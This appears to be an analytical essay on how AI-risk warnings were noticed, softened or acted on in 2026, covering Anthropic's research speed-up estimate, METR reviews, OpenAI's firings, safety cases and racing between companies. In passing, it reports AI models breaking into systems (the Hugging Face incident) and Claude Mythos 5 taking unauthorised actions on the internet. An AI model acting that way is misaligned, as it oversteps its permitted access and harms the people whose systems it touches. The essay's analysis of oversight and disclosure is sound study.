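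In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that Anthropic gave to METR, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

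The public wording hid how close the estimate was to two. If the true figure was equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.6 and 2.3, the chance that it exceeded two would be 43%, which few readers would guess from "not yet". News coverage conveyed even less of this uncertainty. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported only that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

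METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing dated 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

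Anthropic's staff had noticed the possibility and written it down, so this was not a blind spot. The failure was in communication, because the company softened the warning when it passed it on to the public. Self-interest could explain the softer wording, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to play down the danger and to make its technology sound powerful. Honest uncertainty could also explain it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

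The evidence supports him on that point. Most of METR's team settled on a speed-up of about two, but said that 1.3 or three would not have surprised them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, perhaps because it involves waiting for a model to train, the overall speed-up is only 1.85. Outsiders had also guessed too low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

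### Dismissals and resignations

OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details.

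The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

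Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying to pass on a warning. Without the investigation's findings or the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or protecting itself. A blind spot is the least likely explanation, because the company had noticed the danger and invited METR to examine it.

The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings has discouraged others from speaking freely. Even a small effect could matter. If ten employees know of a flaw and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 89%. If each becomes half as likely to report it, the chance falls to 65%.

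Resignations could have a similar effect, since the chance would be 67% if five of the ten left. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

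People who resign in protest are usually among the most dissatisfied, so their views may not be typical. Some who stayed are also worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. He and Coxon seem to agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether to work at the company.

| Case | Where the warning failed | Most likely explanation | Evidence that would change this |
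|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that Anthropic overlooked until July | Noticing | Blind spot | A manager's refusal of an earlier request to search |
| Anthropic's July account of the break-ins | Believing | Haste, perhaps with motivated reasoning | Internal messages from July that rejected the account |
| Eleven-month gap in the classifiers | Noticing | Blind spot | Earlier reports of the gap by staff |
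| Speed-up of Anthropic's research | Passing on | Honest uncertainty or self-interest | Drafts showing who softened the wording and why |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Passing on, if the researchers are right | Undecided | The findings of OpenAI's investigation |
| Resignations | Acting, according to those who left | Honest disagreement or rivalry | Safety proposals that managers rejected, with their reasons |

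Anthropic appears in most rows of the table partly because it published more than it had to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily revealing alarming information and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. A company that never searched its records would not appear in the table, so the cases can't show which company has the most blind spots.

### Why a developer's own safety argument invites motivated reasoning

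A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar form, using eight main claims to assess the risk of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. The seventh claim is that the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong. A blind spot could make that claim false without undermining any of the evidence the company had thought to collect.

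In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied an argument that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping hackers. The argument rests on the claims that the model would not help people carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack, each of which depends on further claims and evidence. For a small part of the argument, with seven components, they found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every component (0.993^7 is about 0.95).

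This arithmetic means that a small bias in each component can greatly change confidence in the conclusion. Suppose an impartial assessor has 97% confidence in each component and therefore 81% confidence in the conclusion. A colleague who hopes to release the model gives each component 99.3%. Nobody could prove any one of her figures wrong, but together they reduce the doubt about the conclusion from 19% to 5%. The experiments on auditors and hired advisers suggest that she might not notice her own bias.

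Car electronics and aircraft software have external standards for how much safety work is enough, but Barrett and colleagues know of none for frontier AI, so each developer decides for itself. A team that has found a convincing argument that its system is safe has little reason to keep looking for flaws, especially if finding one would delay a release.

The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must be true, so it counts less against safety cases in general than it may seem to. A second argument for the same claim would help, just as an independent check of the 737 MAX would have, but two arguments from the same team could easily share an error.

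Barrett and colleagues write that developers who assess their own systems have "inevitable blindspots." They recommend explicitly assigning people inside and outside the company to look for flaws in the safety case. They also propose having language models estimate the probabilities in place of human experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But if the models share a mistaken assumption, the same mistake will appear every time.

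### What outside reviewers can correct

Outside reviewers have found errors that the developer missed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of staff about their use of a model. Anthropic cited the survey in arguing that the risk was very low. A "no" presumably supported that argument, but one error is weak evidence of bias, since an innocent error also has a good chance of supporting the company's argument.

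METR had a more basic objection, that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. If the reviewers had only checked whether the conclusion was right, they would have missed how poorly Anthropic had supported it.

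The prospect of an outside review can help, since Anthropic found its January incident while preparing records for METR. But reviewers can only examine what they receive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) received only the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments.

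METR had much better access for its assessment of the research speed-up, including interviews and test scores for unreleased models, but it did not try those models itself. Readers still can't check much of METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said the redacted evidence could help other developers move faster. That would be bad for both safety and Anthropic's profits, so readers can't tell from the redactions which concern mattered more.

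### How events move officials

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change what legislators discuss. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Such events have most influence when organised groups are ready to use them. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, and it passed a law the year after the spill.

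The Hugging Face break-in fits the definition well. It happened suddenly, had a named victim and suggested that a more capable model could do worse. Soon afterwards, the British government's AI Security Institute found a problem in its own tests. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This time the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

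Most of the events of September were warnings rather than harms. Coxon resigned, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call. The Center for AI Safety reported that public attention to AI's dangers surged.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). His objection concerned who would benefit from the rules, whether or not the danger was real.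 Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence it had withheld from METR's readers.

These exchanges show that the subject had reached people close to power, but not how much official attention it gained. Researchers could measure this by counting the witnesses who spoke about AI at congressional hearings before and after September. They would need to keep counting for at least a year, since legislators may lose interest when news coverage declines.

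The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers lacked most of the features of a focusing event. It had no single dramatic day, and Anthropic disclosed it in a 186-page report. When ABC News described the turmoil at AI companies in October, it mentioned the break-ins but not the gap. One article is weak evidence of neglect, but Birkland's theory would predict the omission. The gap may have deserved at least as much attention as the break-ins, which exposed data, because it concerned chemical and biological weapons, which kill people.

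### Rivalry between companies

The leaders of several frontier AI companies have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic and that development should slow down, so they are almost certainly aware of the danger. They may keep going because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind, which would make competition the problem rather than a cognitive blind spot.

Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. A company gains 30 if it is ahead and loses 30 if it is behind, and each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Each company that races raises the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 20 for each of them. The first company's results are as follows.

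| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 0 | −50 |
| Company races | +10 | −40 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both lose 40 if both race and nothing if both slow down. Their executives fully understand the danger and race anyway. Executives with a blind spot, who thought racing added only 0.2 points, would also race, so an outsider can't tell from the race whether executives have a blind spot.

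Executives' beliefs about the risk still matter if the risk is large enough. If racing adds more than three points to the risk, each company does better by slowing down, even if its rival doesn't. If the true figure is four points and the executives believe it is two, they race because they have misjudged the danger, and better evidence alone could stop them. So rivalry fully explains why they race only if they have judged the risk about right.

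Rivalry explains some of the 2026 cases better than others. It fits the complaint by staff who resigned that companies accept the danger and carry on. It also fits Anthropic's support for a coordinated, verifiable slowdown, since a company trapped in a race should welcome rules that bind its rivals, although Amodei opposes a general pause. Rivalry poorly explains why nobody at Anthropic searched the test records before July, because the search took a day and gave away nothing to competitors. At most, production pressure may have kept staff too busy to think of it.

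### The charge that talk of risk delays rules

In *The AI distraction machine*, Geoff Mulgan (2026) doubts that the leaders' warnings are evidence of good intentions. He argues that they must say AI will transform the world to raise money, but if it is that powerful, people will ask why private companies should control it. He thinks they escape this contradiction by talking about risk in ways that help them avoid binding rules.

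Mulgan describes seven moves by AI companies. They fund harmless ethics projects, issue vague statements about extinction and make AI sound magical. They call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, place their own people near government, and threaten to invest elsewhere. Above all, they block new institutions that could challenge them. One of his examples is the open letter that followed a 2015 meeting of AI leaders in Puerto Rico. The letter called for research to make AI beneficial, and he thinks nobody acted on it.

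Mulgan also criticises the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, which launched the institute that later reported the Mythos 5 incident. He considers the institute's tests important but says they address only a tiny fraction of AI's risks. According to him, Amazon, not a government institute, gave the first warnings about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Some of the companies' conduct doesn't fit Mulgan's view that the leaders know what they are doing and act out of self-interest. Anthropic published accounts of break-ins by its models and let METR publish a finding that Anthropic's risk report had understated a danger. Amodei's November plan, which came three months after Mulgan's essay, would let the government block a company's training runs. Someone trying to prevent any institution from challenging him would be unlikely to propose that, though Amodei may expect Congress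 to reject it.

Mulgan and Sacks both suspect the companies' motives, but Mulgan thinks the companies use talk of risk to avoid rules, while Sacks thinks Amodei is using it to get rules that suit him. A company could do both by supporting a law that burdens small rivals and opposing one that would limit its own models. Competition also gives the companies an innocent reason to want rules for everyone, so their public support for regulation is compatible with all three explanations.

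The companies' private actions are more informative. Mulgan reports that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry spent over $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. These totals show that the companies want influence, but not what they want it for. American lobbying disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on, but not whether it supported them. The companies' private letters to legislators about a bill with a real chance of passing would be better evidence.
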